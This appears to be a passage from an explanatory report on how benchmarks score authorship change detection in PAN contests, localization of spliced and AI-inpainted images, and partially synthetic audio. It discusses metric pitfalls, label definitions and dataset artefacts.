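The hard set shows whether a program can detect a change of author when the topic stays the same, but not whether it wrongly reports a change of author when one author moves to a new topic. An evaluator could test that with single-author documents that cover several subjects.

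### The 2025 contest

Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*, describe building the documents from Reddit discussions about world news, politics, history and legal advice. They removed quotes, links and emojis, split the posts into sentences, and measured how similar the sentences were in meaning and style. They then combined sentences into documents, using these similarities to control the difficulty. The overview gives the easy set the highest similarity threshold, which contradicts its description of the difficulty levels and is probably a slip.

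Twelve teams submitted software, which the organisers ran on hidden test documents.

| Macro-F1 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team on each set | 0.959 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Median of the twelve teams | 0.914 | 0.779 | 0.715 |
| Program that never reports a change | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 |
| Best team in 2024 (paragraphs) | 0.991 | 0.887 | 0.863 |

The third row is the baseline for the others. Its values imply that the author changes at about 22% of sentence boundaries in the easy and medium sets and 17% in the hard set. Three teams scored between 0.467 and 0.484 on the hard set, which is close to the baseline, so their systems had learned almost nothing useful there.

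The median score falls from the easy set to the medium set to the hard set, as intended. But the two leading teams on the hard set did slightly better on it than on the medium set. Both had trained DeBERTa on the contest's data. Either their models had learned to recognise individual style unusually well, or the hard set contained some other clue.

### What the hard set may have given away

Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, suggested that clue might be the wording of replies. A Reddit comment often replies to the one before it, so it may begin with "Ah" or "Yeah". In a hard-set document about Chinese spy balloons, every sentence is on the same subject, but words like these still mark where a new commenter begins. A program could learn to detect replies instead of comparing styles.

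In PAN's overview for 2026, Bevendorff and colleagues announced that the contest had switched to fan fiction, stories by fans that reuse existing characters and settings. Because fan fiction is narrative prose, it should contain fewer replies between authors than the earlier material. Sung and colleagues ran the same kinds of system on both years' data.

| Macro-F1 | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
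|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa with a classifier | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| DeBERTa with contrastive training | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.550 | 0.489 |
| Mistral style embeddings, with context | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.707 | 0.743 |
| DeBERTa and Mistral combined, with context | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.718 | 0.769 |
| Baseline | 0.440 | 0.453 | 0.489 | 0.442 |

The two DeBERTa systems reproduce the leading 2025 entries. For the style embeddings, Sung and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B on posts, reviews, emails and stories to give texts by the same author similar embeddings. A small neural network then compared the sentences on either side of each boundary. "With context" means that the network also received a few more sentences from each side, which helped most on the 2025 hard set and the 2026 medium set.

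The contrastive DeBERTa system fell from 0.827 on the 2025 hard set to 0.489 on the 2026 one, not far above the baseline, even though the 2026 training set was much larger. The 2026 scores are unofficial and may also be too high, because they come from the validation set that the researchers had used to choose the decision threshold and the best version of each model. PAN's *Shared Tasks* (2026) lists an overview by the organisers and talks by three teams for 24 September 2026, but no scores.

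Part of the drop on the medium set probably comes from a larger share of neighbouring sentence pairs with the same author. The 2025 baseline scores are those of a program that never reports a change. If the 2026 baseline works the same way, its score of 0.489 on the medium set implies that about 96% of the pairs there have the same author, compared with about 78% in 2025. A program that finds 80% of author changes and wrongly flags 5% of same-author pairs has a macro-F1 of 0.875 if 200 of 1,000 pairs are changes. With the same error rates but only 40 changes, it makes 48 false alarms and 32 correct flags, and its macro-F1 falls to 0.75.

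This can't explain the drop on the hard set. By the same calculation, the author changes at about 21% of the boundaries in the 2026 hard set, slightly more than in 2025. That should have raised the scores a little.

The reply words are a plausible explanation, but Sung and colleagues inferred it from sample documents and did not test it. Fan fiction also differs from Reddit in other ways, such as its dialogue and its longer sentences (about 28 words on average, compared with 20). Researchers could test the explanation directly by deleting the reply words from the 2025 documents and measuring how far the scores fall. Until someone does, the score of 0.83 on the 2025 hard set is poor evidence that a program can tell similar writers apart by style alone.

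The DeBERTa classifier scored 1.000 on the 2026 version of the easy set, so that set can hardly be useful for comparing good systems.

Sung and colleagues also built documents from five other genres, with two to four authors in each. DeBERTa scored 0.913 on posts from a science and technology forum but 0.609 on instructions, whose standard wording leaves less room for personal style. The researchers matched the sources by genre, not by topic, so the technical vocabulary in the forum posts may have helped the model detect some changes of author. Each author appears only once per document, so these documents don't test whether a model can recognize an author who returns.

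### Stitched documents and real co-authors

Software that joins sentences by different people can record exactly where the author changes, so the labels are certain and take little work to produce. But the sentences can end up out of order. In a medium example from the 2026 data, the text describes friends arriving at a restaurant table before it describes the ceremony, which happens earlier in the story. Two neighbouring sentences by the same author may therefore not follow from each other, though in a real document they usually would. This could make the task harder for reasons unrelated to style.

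The 2017 documents were closer to ordinary writing in that hired writers had each composed a text on a set topic, reusing material from web pages. Tschuggnall and colleagues treated every web page as a different author, so their labels record the source of a passage rather than who wrote it. Two pages could have the same author, and the hired writer's own choices could affect the whole text. Because each document stayed on one topic, programs could rely less on changes of subject to find borders. This, along with the weaker methods of the time, may partly explain why they barely beat evenly spaced borders.

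Real co-authors also try to sound alike by agreeing on terms, smoothing the transitions and often letting one person edit the final draft. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that current datasets don't reflect this kind of collaboration. A program that does well on stitched comments could therefore miss most of the changes of author in a jointly written report, and the contest scores don't measure how many it would miss.

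A more basic difficulty is that co-authors rewrite each other's sentences, while under PAN's rules every sentence has exactly one author. Suppose A wrote "The clinic closed in May because it lost its funding", and B changed it to "The clinic closed in May after the council cut a grant". An edit history would show that six of the eleven words are B's, much as AITDNA's logs show which words came from a model, but it would not settle where the author changes. If A wrote the sentences on either side, labelling this one by who wrote most of its words creates two author changes, while labelling it by who wrote the first draft creates none.

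## How are spliced and AI-inpainted images scored?

An evaluator can label an edited photograph more finely than a co-written sentence, because every pixel can have its own label. The labels usually come from a mask, which maps the pixels that count as altered. Splicing pastes part of one photograph into another, while copy-move pastes part of a photograph elsewhere in the same photograph. In AI inpainting, a person selects a region and a generative model fills it, often following a text instruction such as "a parked car".

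Software that makes an edit can save the mask automatically, but someone has to draw the mask for edited pictures found online. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision*, call this expensive because altered regions often have irregular shapes and ambiguous boundaries.

### Scoring a small edit

Suppose a photograph has a million pixels and the mask covers 4% of them, or 40,000. Four programs try to mark the altered pixels.

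| Program | Accuracy | F1 | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 96.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Marks everything | 4.0% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| A: marks 90% of the edit and 10% of the rest | 90.0% | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| B: marks 60% of the edit and 1% of the rest | 97.4% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Program A has lower accuracy than a program that marks nothing. Kwon, Nam and colleagues (2021) give this problem with accuracy as their reason for using F1 in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*.

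The AUROC values assume that each program scores every pixel 0 or 1, with ties counting half. Program A does well on this measure because it wrongly marks only 10% of the unaltered pixels, but that 10% amounts to 96,000 pixels, more than twice the area of the edit. Program B has a much better map despite its lower AUROC.

The same reversal can happen with real systems. In *OCBI* (2026), a new localization program has a higher F1 than an older one on all five test datasets, but a lower average AUROC. In *IMDL-BenCo*, a benchmark for finding image manipulation, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also warn that pixel-level AUROC overestimates performance.

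Ma and colleagues also complain that papers report several different measures under the name F1. For the program that marks nothing, the ordinary F1, calculated for the altered pixels only, is 0. Macro-F1, which averages the scores for altered and unaltered pixels, is 0.49. Weighting those two scores by their share of the image gives 0.94, and micro-F1, which here equals accuracy, is 0.96. Ma and colleagues recommend the ordinary F1.

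Ordinary F1 is undefined when a model correctly marks nothing as edited in an untouched photograph, so evaluators need another measure for such images. *DINO-FIL* (2026), for example, reports false positives on them separately.

### Fixed and tuned thresholds

Most localization programs score each pixel from 0 to 1 and mark those above 0.5. Suppose a program gives every altered pixel 0.4 and every other pixel 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5 it marks nothing and its F1 is 0, but with a threshold of 0.3 it marks exactly the altered pixels and its F1 is 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is 1 in both cases.

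Kwon and colleagues note that some studies try many thresholds on each image and report the best result, which produces much higher scores. Such a score shows how much information the program's output contains, but not how well the program would work in use, because nobody can pick the best threshold for an image without already having the mask. They use a threshold of 0.5 throughout, and add average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, to measure performance over all thresholds.

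A comparison can also mix the two approaches. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026), which tests programs on images that models edited from written instructions, uses a threshold of 0.5 for most programs but sets ObjectFormer's at the equal error rate. If that threshold came from the test images, ObjectFormer had an advantage over programs that happen to give low scores.

A fairer method is to fix one threshold using separate validation images. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) does this for verdicts on whole images, using the threshold with the highest F1. But 55% of its validation images are manipulated, so flagging every image already gives an F1 of 0.71. A weak detector may not beat that score at any threshold, and the chosen threshold then flags nearly every image. The paper therefore also reports results at the threshold with the largest difference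 between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which is 0 when every image is flagged.

### Which part is the insertion?

Suppose someone joins parts of two beach photographs taken by cameras that left different patterns of noise. A program can find the border without being able to tell which side is the "original". If the dataset's mask marks the right-hand 60% of the picture and the program marks the left-hand 40%, the program's F1 is 0, even though it separated the two sources perfectly.

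Permuted F1 deals with this by also scoring the program's map with marked and unmarked pixels swapped, and keeping the better result. If *G* is the true mask, *P* the program's map and *P*ᶜ the swapped map, then

permuted F1 = max(F1(*G*, *P*), F1(*G*, *P*ᶜ)).

The beach program has a permuted F1 of 1. Kwon and colleagues explain that the measure shows how well a program separates the two regions, not whether it correctly identifies the inserted one. Ma and colleagues object that a completely wrong map should score 0, but the swap can give it a high score when the mask is large.

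Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different attributes. The swap is fair when the question is whether the regions come from the same source, because the two sides of the beach are interchangeable. When the question is which region somebody inserted, the swap counts a wrong answer as right. It is even harder to justify for AI inpainting, because one region came from a model and the other from a camera, and confusing them is a serious mistake.

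Permuted F1 also gives a blank map a score above zero, because swapping turns it into a full one. That score is only about 8% when the mask covers 4% of the image, but it rises with the size of the mask. On COVERAGE, a set of copy-move images that Kwon and colleagues used, two unrelated programs both scored exactly 19.57%. Both also left at least 99.9% of the pixels in authentic images unmarked. Most likely, they marked almost nothing in the forgeries either, and 19.57% is the score of a blank map. If so, the 41.27% scored by CAT-Net, the researchers' own program, is better compared with about 20% than with 0.

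Copy-move edits raise a related problem because the picture contains the same object twice. The masks in GRIP, another dataset, originally covered both the copy and its source. Kwon and colleagues removed the source objects from the masks by hand to match the other datasets. A program that marks both objects would get a perfect F1 with the original masks but about 0.67 with the new ones, because half of what it marks would now be wrong.

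### Is a re-rendered background altered?

Many inpainting models use an encoder to compress the whole picture into a smaller set of numbers, generate new content for the selected region, and use a decoder to rebuild every pixel from the result. The output is a fully regenerated image, including the background, even though only the selected region was meant to change. Some editing programs then paste the new region into the original photograph, which produces a spliced image with an untouched background.

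Suppose a model replaces a cat that covers 4% of a photograph and re-renders the rest. If the ground-truth mask covers only the new cat, a program that marks only the cat gets an F1 of 1, and one that marks the whole picture gets 0.08. If every re-rendered pixel counts as altered, the scores are reversed.

The first labelling follows from the definition used by Ma and colleagues, who restrict manipulation to partial changes that affect what an image means. In *DiffusionPrint*, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) build a program based on this labelling. They found that re-rendering weakens the fine detail in real parts of a picture, making them resemble AI-generated parts. They therefore trained the program to treat a piece of a real photograph and its re-rendered versions as equivalent, and to separate both from generated content. Replacing an older noise-based signal with the program's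 output improved localization by up to 28% on mask types absent from the training data.

The second labelling comes from comparing the edited picture with the original. The masks for Columbia, an older set of spliced photographs, came from such a comparison, and Shang and colleagues also define their pixel labels on pairs of original and tampered images. The comparison finds the inserted part of a spliced image, but it can select almost all of a regenerated image, depending on how large a difference must be to count as a change.

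*Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) adds a third category, "ambiguous", for pixels that changed outside the intended edit, and gives them their own weight in the score. This makes the uncertainty visible, but the result then depends on the weight chosen. If every pixel outside the intended edit changed, for example, a weight of 0 would let a program that marks the whole picture score as well as one that marks only the intended edit.

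Inpainting sometimes changes the background in ways that matter. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used model, visibly discolours the whole picture. In a study described below, people's faces changed even when they were outside the selected region. A face-recognition program gave them an average similarity of 0.912 to the originals, where an unchanged face would score 1. As with a re-encoded recording, the right label depends on the question. A court checking a suspect's face should treat such a background as altered, but a newsroom that only wants to know which object was replaced need not.

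### Spliced and regenerated versions of the same edit

*TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of inpainted images that distinguishes spliced images from fully regenerated ones. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, March 2026) extended the set to 271,788 edited images made from 3,124 photographs. Its additions include edits by FLUX.1, a newer family of models. In both versions, the mask covers only the intended edit, so the re-rendered background in fully regenerated images counts as authentic.

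The table gives the average F1, at a threshold of 0.5, for edits that replace an object. The last two rows are for programs that the researchers retrained on regenerated images.

| Program | Stable Diffusion 2, spliced | Stable Diffusion 2, regenerated | FLUX.1 [dev], spliced | FLUX.1 [dev], regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| TruFor | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
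| MMFusion | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| TruFor, retrained | – | 0.49 | – | 0.82 |
| MMFusion, retrained | – | 0.48 | – | 0.81 |

Scores fall from the spliced to the regenerated versions because these programs look for inconsistent traces of a camera or of file compression. A spliced region has different traces from the photograph around it, but re-rendering removes that difference. Scores on spliced images can also drop sharply when the files are resaved. In the 2024 study, resaving spliced Stable Diffusion 2 edits as JPEG files at quality 80 reduced CAT-Net's F1 from 0.87 to 0.05.

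Programs can be retrained to find the edit in a regenerated image, but the skill doesn't transfer well to other generators. After training only on FLUX.1 edits of objects, MMFusion scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on such edits and 0.10 on edits by Stable Diffusion 2. Mareen and colleagues can't explain why the retrained programs do so much better on FLUX.1, since their measures of picture quality don't account for the difference.

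Part of the improvement may come from detectors learning what people usually edit. Mareen and colleagues also made images in which an inpainting model filled a randomly placed rectangle. MMFusion, trained on edited objects from all the inpainting models, averaged an F1 of 0.65 on objects and 0.51 on the rectangles. In one example, a retrained version of TruFor marked an untouched tennis racket and missed the altered rectangle in the background. Adding random rectangles to the training data largely corrected this, which suggests the detector had been relying partly on the subject of the photograph.

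Mareen and colleagues also tested 17 detectors that output one verdict for the whole image. They used only the regenerated versions because such detectors consistently fail on spliced ones. The detector B-Free had an AUROC of 1.00 on objects edited by Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, and 0.85 to 0.88 on those edited by the three FLUX.1 models. Whole-image detectors thus do well on the version where localization programs do worst, plausibly because they respond to the re-rendered background rather than to the edit.

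### Does the size of the edit matter?

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, December 2025) tested how detection varies with the size of the edited area. It ran three detectors, trained only on real photographs and fully AI-generated images, on 337,272 inpainted pictures and 30,620 real ones. All three performed close to chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the image, and much better when it covered more than 20%. The best detector, built on the vision model DINOv3, matched its performance on fully generated images only once the edit covered about 65% of the image.

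It is hard to attribute this entirely to size, because the large and small edits came from different models.

| Inpainting model | Average share of the image edited | AUROC of the DINOv3 detector |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa, BrushNet, PowerPaint and MAT | 56.4% | 0.88–0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Adobe Firefly and three FLUX.1 models | 5.5% | 0.41–0.45 |

The newest models made the smallest edits, so the detector could have failed because of the model, the size of the edit, or both. Pandolfini and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. To separate the two effects, they would need every model to make edits of the same size.

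Their comparison of editing methods has the same weakness. Its overall figures probably reflect which models are in each group more than the effect of re-rendering. The DINOv3 detector had an overall AUROC of 0.71 on edits confined to the mask and 0.60 on full regeneration, but it reached 0.96 and 0.92 on regenerated images from Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. The study also lists Firefly under full regeneration, although Mareen and colleagues state that it produces only spliced images.

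### Testing what detectors respond to

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, compared images that differ in only one respect, using a method they call Inpainting Exchange. Each of their 30,000 matched triplets contains a real photograph, an ordinary inpainted version with a re-rendered background, and a control with the same generated region but the original background. The photographs show faces, street scenes, indoor scenes and general subjects, and three inpainting models made the edits. All 90,000 images went through the same JPEG compression, so detectors can't tell them apart by file format.

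A detector that recognises generated content should do about equally well on the ordinary version and the control. Most of the detectors that worked on ordinary inpainting did not do equally well on both. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of real and edited images.

| Detector | Ordinary inpainting | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
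| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% |

The commercial results come from 1,000 images per detector. Nearly all the new errors were misses. Hive flagged 83% of the ordinary edits but only 10% of the controls. On the control test, 94% of its flags were still correct, so a user who checked only the flagged images would not notice the misses.

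Across all 16 detectors, those that did best on ordinary inpainting lost the most accuracy. This is partly inevitable, since a detector such as UnivFD, which starts close to 50%, has little accuracy to lose. Blurring, a patch of light and JPEG compression left Hive's accuracy at 88% or higher, so the fall doesn't come from a general loss of picture quality.

#### Small edits

In this dataset, 76% of the edits cover at most 20% of the picture. B-Free's results differ greatly between small and large edits, which its overall score doesn't show. When the edit covered under 5% of the image, B-Free flagged 95% of the ordinary versions but 51% of the controls. When it covered over 40%, B-Free flagged 100% of the ordinary versions and 99% of the controls. Size matters for the controls, where the generated region is the only evidence. It can't explain the 44-point gap between the two versions of the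 smallest edits, because the generated regions in each pair are identical.

B-Free lost much of its detection ability on small edits, but it still performed clearly better than chance. It flagged 51% of the edited images and wrongly flagged only about 2% of real photographs. A detector that flagged images at random at that 2% rate would find only about 2% of the edits, so Nebioglu and colleagues are too harsh in describing the 51% as chance.

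#### Separating the causes

Unlike the ordinary versions, the controls have an original background and a seam where the two parts meet. Nebioglu and colleagues ran a factorial test, which varies such features separately, to find out which one mattered. These are the results for Corvi2023.

| Image | Generated region | Re-rendered background | Seam | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | no | no | no | 1% |
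| Photograph re-rendered with no edit | no | yes | no | 91% |
| Original region in a re-rendered background | no | yes | yes | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainting | yes | yes | no | 89% |
| Control | yes | no | yes | 11% |
| Inpainting by a model that works directly on pixels | yes | no | no | 10% |

In the second row, the detector flagged 91% of photographs that contained no generated object. With a re-rendered background, adding generated content raised the rate only from 88% to 89%. With an original background, the rate was about 10 points higher than for real photographs, so the detector did respond to the edit, though the seam seems to have made little difference.

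The caption of the published table gives every variant a true label of "real", even those with a generated region. This contradicts the main experiment, where ordinary inpainting and the controls both count as fake. The label doesn't change the rates, but it determines whether a high rate is good or bad.

A second check tested Corvi2023 on parts of the images. It was 94.9% accurate when given only the background of ordinary inpainted images, slightly better than with the whole image. It was about 75% accurate when given only the edited region, for both the ordinary versions and the controls. The edited region therefore contains evidence that the detector can use but barely does when given the whole image.

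Nebioglu and colleagues traced 97% of the change in the background's fine detail to the compression and rebuilding alone. The process discards much of a camera's random sensor noise, which carries no meaning and is hard to compress. They also give a formal argument. Let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and edited images, a measure of how different the two sets are. It is the sum of a background term and a term for the edited region given its background:

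*D* = *D* + *D*(region | background).

In the controls, the first term is 0. With equal numbers of real and edited images, no detector can have an accuracy above ½ + √(*D*/8), so this ceiling falls when *D* falls. The proof requires the loss of the background term to outweigh any increase in the other term. The researchers found that this holds for edits covering up to about 80% of the image. The proof shows that the ceiling is lower for the controls, but it doesn't show that the best possible detector would be close to guessing.

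#### Can training fix it?

The researchers retrained four general-purpose image models on either the ordinary edits or the controls. Those trained on ordinary edits were 82% to 98% accurate on new ordinary edits but at most 60% on controls. Training on controls raised accuracy on controls to between 63% and 75%. One model trained on an equal mixture of both was 88.8% accurate on ordinary edits and 68.1% on controls, but only 57.8% on controls made with FLUX.1, which was not in its training data.

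Some of the failure comes from the threshold, since one model trained on ordinary edits was 59.8% accurate on the controls but had an AUROC of 0.825. A lower threshold wouldn't make the commercial detectors accurate, because their AUROC on the controls was below 0.6.

The three main inpainting models are old, but Corvi2023, DDA, B-Free and Hive also lost accuracy in further tests with SDXL and FLUX.1. Hive's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.6% with FLUX.1. Some common editing programs already produce images like the controls, because they keep the original background. The study doesn't cover closed commercial tools that re-render the entire picture and provide no mask.

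#### What people noticed

Nebioglu and colleagues also showed 153 people from ten countries one image at a time and asked whether it was real or AI-edited. Participants correctly identified 63.8% of the ordinary inpainted images and 56.2% of the controls, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.002).

Participants called 56.2% of the controls edited, about twice the 28.4% rate for real photographs. Here too, the rate for real photographs is the right comparison, not the 50% implied when the researchers interpret 56.2% as close to guessing. With equal numbers of real and edited images, participants' accuracy would have been 67.7% for ordinary inpainting and 63.9% for the controls. People were somewhat less accurate on the controls, while the commercial detectors lost nearly all their accuracy above chance.

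The drop may also have a different cause. When the comparison was limited to edits that avoided the most noticeable part of the picture, people's success fell from 70.6% to 55.1% on portraits but hardly changed on indoor scenes (57.9% and 57.3%). Re-rendering visibly distorts faces, so participants may have noticed an odd face in the portraits that the edit was never meant to change.

### Is a processing trace fair evidence?

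A defender of these detectors could reply that the trace in the background is real evidence that somebody used an AI tool, because an ordinary photograph doesn't pass through an image generator's encoder and decoder. A photography contest that bans all such tools would want a detector that finds this trace. The detector would also be useful to a platform whose users mostly upload regenerated images.

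If the test claims to measure whether "an AI model processed this file", the reply works for the re-rendered photographs with no edit, and Corvi2023 was right to flag 91% of them. If it claims to measure whether "this image contains AI-generated content", meaning something the camera didn't see, those flags are false positives. The controls are positives under both definitions because a model made part of each one, so the reply doesn't justify missing 89% of them.

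The trace can also appear in honest images because, as Mareen and colleagues point out, generative models can enlarge or compress pictures for harmless reasons. If a newspaper sharpened an authentic photograph with such a program, a detector might correctly flag it as processed, but the flag wouldn't show that anybody had faked the event. A spliced image can lack the trace, so not finding it is weak evidence that nobody used AI.

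The reply is even weaker for localization, because a trace that covers the whole picture can't show which object somebody replaced. But if the task is to find the pixels a model rendered, marking the whole of a regenerated image is correct.

An evaluator can find out which attribute a detector responds to by including authentic images that went through the same processing as the fakes. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* uses such controls and reports a false positive rate for each type of control. A single average could hide that a detector passes untouched photographs but flags every re-rendered one.

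In that benchmark, when a forger replaces the entire background of a portrait, the correct mask is everything except the person. A program that outlines people and marks the rest would get a perfect F1 on these images without detecting any forgery. To counter this shortcut, the benchmark adds a score that counts pixels marked in authentic images and controls as errors, and it analyses small local edits separately.

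As a further check, it trains a simple statistical model on file properties alone, such as format, dimensions and bits per pixel. If that model can separate real images from fakes without using the image content, a detector could be relying on the same properties.

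## How is audio scored when only some of it is synthetic?

Edits in a recording should be simpler to score than edits in a photograph, because they usually have only a start and an end instead of covering an area. However, most detectors cut a recording into short, equal pieces called frames and give each frame one score, and edits rarely start and stop exactly where the frames do. Recordings also have layers, so a voice and the background noise can have different origins at the same moment.

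### Cutting a recording into frames

Early collections of spoofed speech contained only fully synthetic recordings. The *PartialSpoof* dataset first appeared in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021), which found that detectors trained on such recordings did much worse when only part of a recording was synthetic.

For the current version, Zhang and colleagues started with ASVspoof 2019, a collection of genuine and synthetic speech. Their software brought all the recordings to the same volume, so that jumps in loudness wouldn't reveal the edits. Three programs then searched for speech, and the software kept the stretches that at least two of them detected. It swapped these stretches between the genuine and synthetic recordings, overlapping the waveforms where they matched best. It then sampled the results so that small and large shares of synthetic speech were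 equally common. The evaluation set has 63,882 partly synthetic recordings and 7,355 genuine ones. The software made the swaps without regard to meaning, so they only approximate deliberate forgeries, such as changing "lost" to "won".

The software has the exact start and end times of each synthetic stretch. A frame that contains a transition is partly genuine and partly synthetic, so it needs a rule for deriving its label. For example, a 3.2-second recording might contain a 50-millisecond synthetic insertion from 1,012 to 1,062 milliseconds.

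| | 20 ms frames | 160 ms frames |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with any synthetic sound | 4 of 160 | 1 of 20 |
| Time labelled spoofed, any-part rule | 80 ms | 160 ms |
| Time labelled spoofed, majority rule | 40 ms | 0 ms |

The middle two of the four 20-millisecond frames are entirely synthetic, while the first contains 8 milliseconds of synthetic sound and the last contains 2. The any-part rule, which PartialSpoof uses, therefore labels the insertion as longer than it is, and the majority rule labels it as shorter. With 160-millisecond frames, the majority rule removes the insertion from the ground truth.

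Segment length also changes the proportion of test examples labelled as spoofed. In PartialSpoof's evaluation set, 38% of 20-millisecond segments are spoofed, compared with 71% of 640-millisecond segments and 90% of whole recordings.

### Counting frames or measuring time

The usual score for localization is the equal error rate (EER). The point-based EER counts frames, so its false positive rate is the share of genuine frames the detector flags, and its miss rate is the share of spoofed frames it doesn't flag.

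Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Range-Based Equal Error Rate for Spoof Localization*, replace the counts with durations. Their FPR is the fraction of genuine time that the detector flags, and their miss rate is the fraction of synthetic time that it doesn't flag. The calculation uses the exact start and end of each edit, so frames don't need labels.

Suppose that at one cut-off a detector flags the time from 1,020 to 1,080 milliseconds in the example.

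| Scoring | Spoofed part missed | Genuine part flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms frames | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 156 |
| 160 ms frames | 0 of 1 | 0 of 19 |
| Duration | 8 of 50 ms (16%) | 18 of 3,150 ms (0.6%) |

The 160-millisecond result would look just as perfect if the detector had flagged only the audio from 960 to 980 milliseconds, which is entirely genuine. A common way to score longer frames is to take the most suspicious score inside each one, so a false alarm near an edit can count as detecting the edit.

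Zhang and colleagues scored one set of predictions on PartialSpoof in several ways, and the EER varied widely. It was 12.84% with 20-millisecond frames, 8.42% with 160-millisecond frames and 4.06% with 640-millisecond frames, while the range-based EER was 30.40%. They recommend the range-based EER, or frames shorter than those used in training.

The recommendation is sensible, but the frame rule can't explain a figure as high as 30.40%. The same paper reports a similar jump on its development set, where one version of the detector had an EER of 0.83% with 40-millisecond labels and 23.62% with 20-millisecond labels. The two sets of labels differ by only 1.3 percentage points in the share of frames labelled spoofed. If they describe the same edits at the same times, relabelling so few frames could raise the EER to about 3% at most. The jump probably has another cause, such as misaligned labels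 and scores.

A newer study supports this. In *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the same detector, MRM, and measured an EER of 15.57% with 20-millisecond frames and 16.07% by duration.

### Keeping the ground truth independent of the detector

Xiao and colleagues start from the principle that the ground truth must be the same for every detector. If the evaluator cuts the labels to fit each detector's frames, a detector that gives a score every 8 milliseconds is judged against a different ground truth from one that gives a score every 15, so their results aren't comparable. PartialSpoof's published labels largely avoid this problem because they are the same for every detector, although they still exaggerate the length of short edits.

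One alternative is to require a single score for each true segment. This keeps the labels fixed, but it also tells the detector where the edits start and end, which is much of what it is supposed to find. Another is to divide both labels and scores into tiny intervals whose length doesn't depend on any detector. As the intervals shrink, the result approaches the range-based EER.

Xiao and colleagues also ask what a range-based EER means. For whole recordings, if the scores are well calibrated and both kinds of error count equally, the ordinary EER is the highest error rate that a user with the best possible threshold can face, whatever the mix of genuine and fake recordings. The range-based version has the same meaning only if scores behave alike at every moment of a genuine stretch, and likewise for synthetic ones. That seems doubtful, since scores close to a join probably differ from scores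 far from it.

Their own detector predicts a start time, an end time and a score for each suspected edit, rather than labelling frames. They trained it on the exact times. They also trained an ordinary frame-based output on the same internal features and tried combining the two. In the table, an edit counts as matched if the best predicted interval overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Output on PartialSpoof | EER, 20 ms frames | Range-based EER | Edits matched | Average error at start / end |
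|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted intervals | 5.00% | 5.55% | 94.5% | 8.7 / 9.3 ms |
| Frame scores | 5.89% | 6.36% | 78.9% | 14.2 / 17.9 ms |
| Both combined | 4.92% | 5.34% | 80.6% | 13.0 / 14.3 ms |
| MRM, rebuilt | 15.57% | 16.07% | 69.0% | 13.9 / 15.2 ms |

The combined output has the lowest EER but matches far fewer edits than the intervals do, so the best system depends on the measure. The comparison of matched edits somewhat favours the interval detector, because it can propose up to 100 intervals per recording and the measure doesn't penalise wrong ones. The frame-based systems get only the intervals formed by joining neighbouring flagged frames.

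#### Results on other recordings

All of these systems were trained on PartialSpoof, and they generalize poorly to other datasets. LlamaPartialSpoof is a newer English dataset with 10,573 genuine, 33,461 fully fake and 32,194 partly fake recordings. According to He and colleagues, its makers used a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite the transcripts of genuine recordings, then produced the fake speech with five speech generators. Unlike PartialSpoof's random swaps, these edits change what the speaker seems to say.

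Without retraining, the detectors that Xiao and colleagues compared had equal error rates (EERs) between 24% and 45% on LlamaPartialSpoof, where guessing would give 50%. After retraining on part of the dataset, the interval detector's EER on genuine and partly fake recordings fell from 26.2% to 1.8%. The retrained detector had probably learned from the same generators that made the test recordings, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would detect audio from a new generator.

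#### An error in the labels

The third dataset in the study, PartialEdit, contains recordings altered with neural speech editors. Xiao and colleagues trained two detectors on its published labels, and both located the ends of edits much less accurately than the starts. One of them, MRM, was off by an average of 10.7 milliseconds at the start and 127.3 milliseconds at the end.

To find out why, the researchers compared each file with a single edit to the unedited original. The sound matched at the labelled start in 92% of files but at the labelled end in only 37%, because many of the published end times were wrong. The researchers corrected those times and retrained both detectors, which cut MRM's EER from 7.43% to 0.53% and its average error at the end of an edit to 8.4 milliseconds.

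Both of MRM's EERs were computed against the corrected times, so the improvement must come from training. The detector had learned to reproduce the wrong end times. An EER alone wouldn't have revealed this, because it doesn't separate errors at the start of an edit from errors at the end. The check also required the original recordings, which an evaluator won't have for audio found online.

### What an equal error rate can hide

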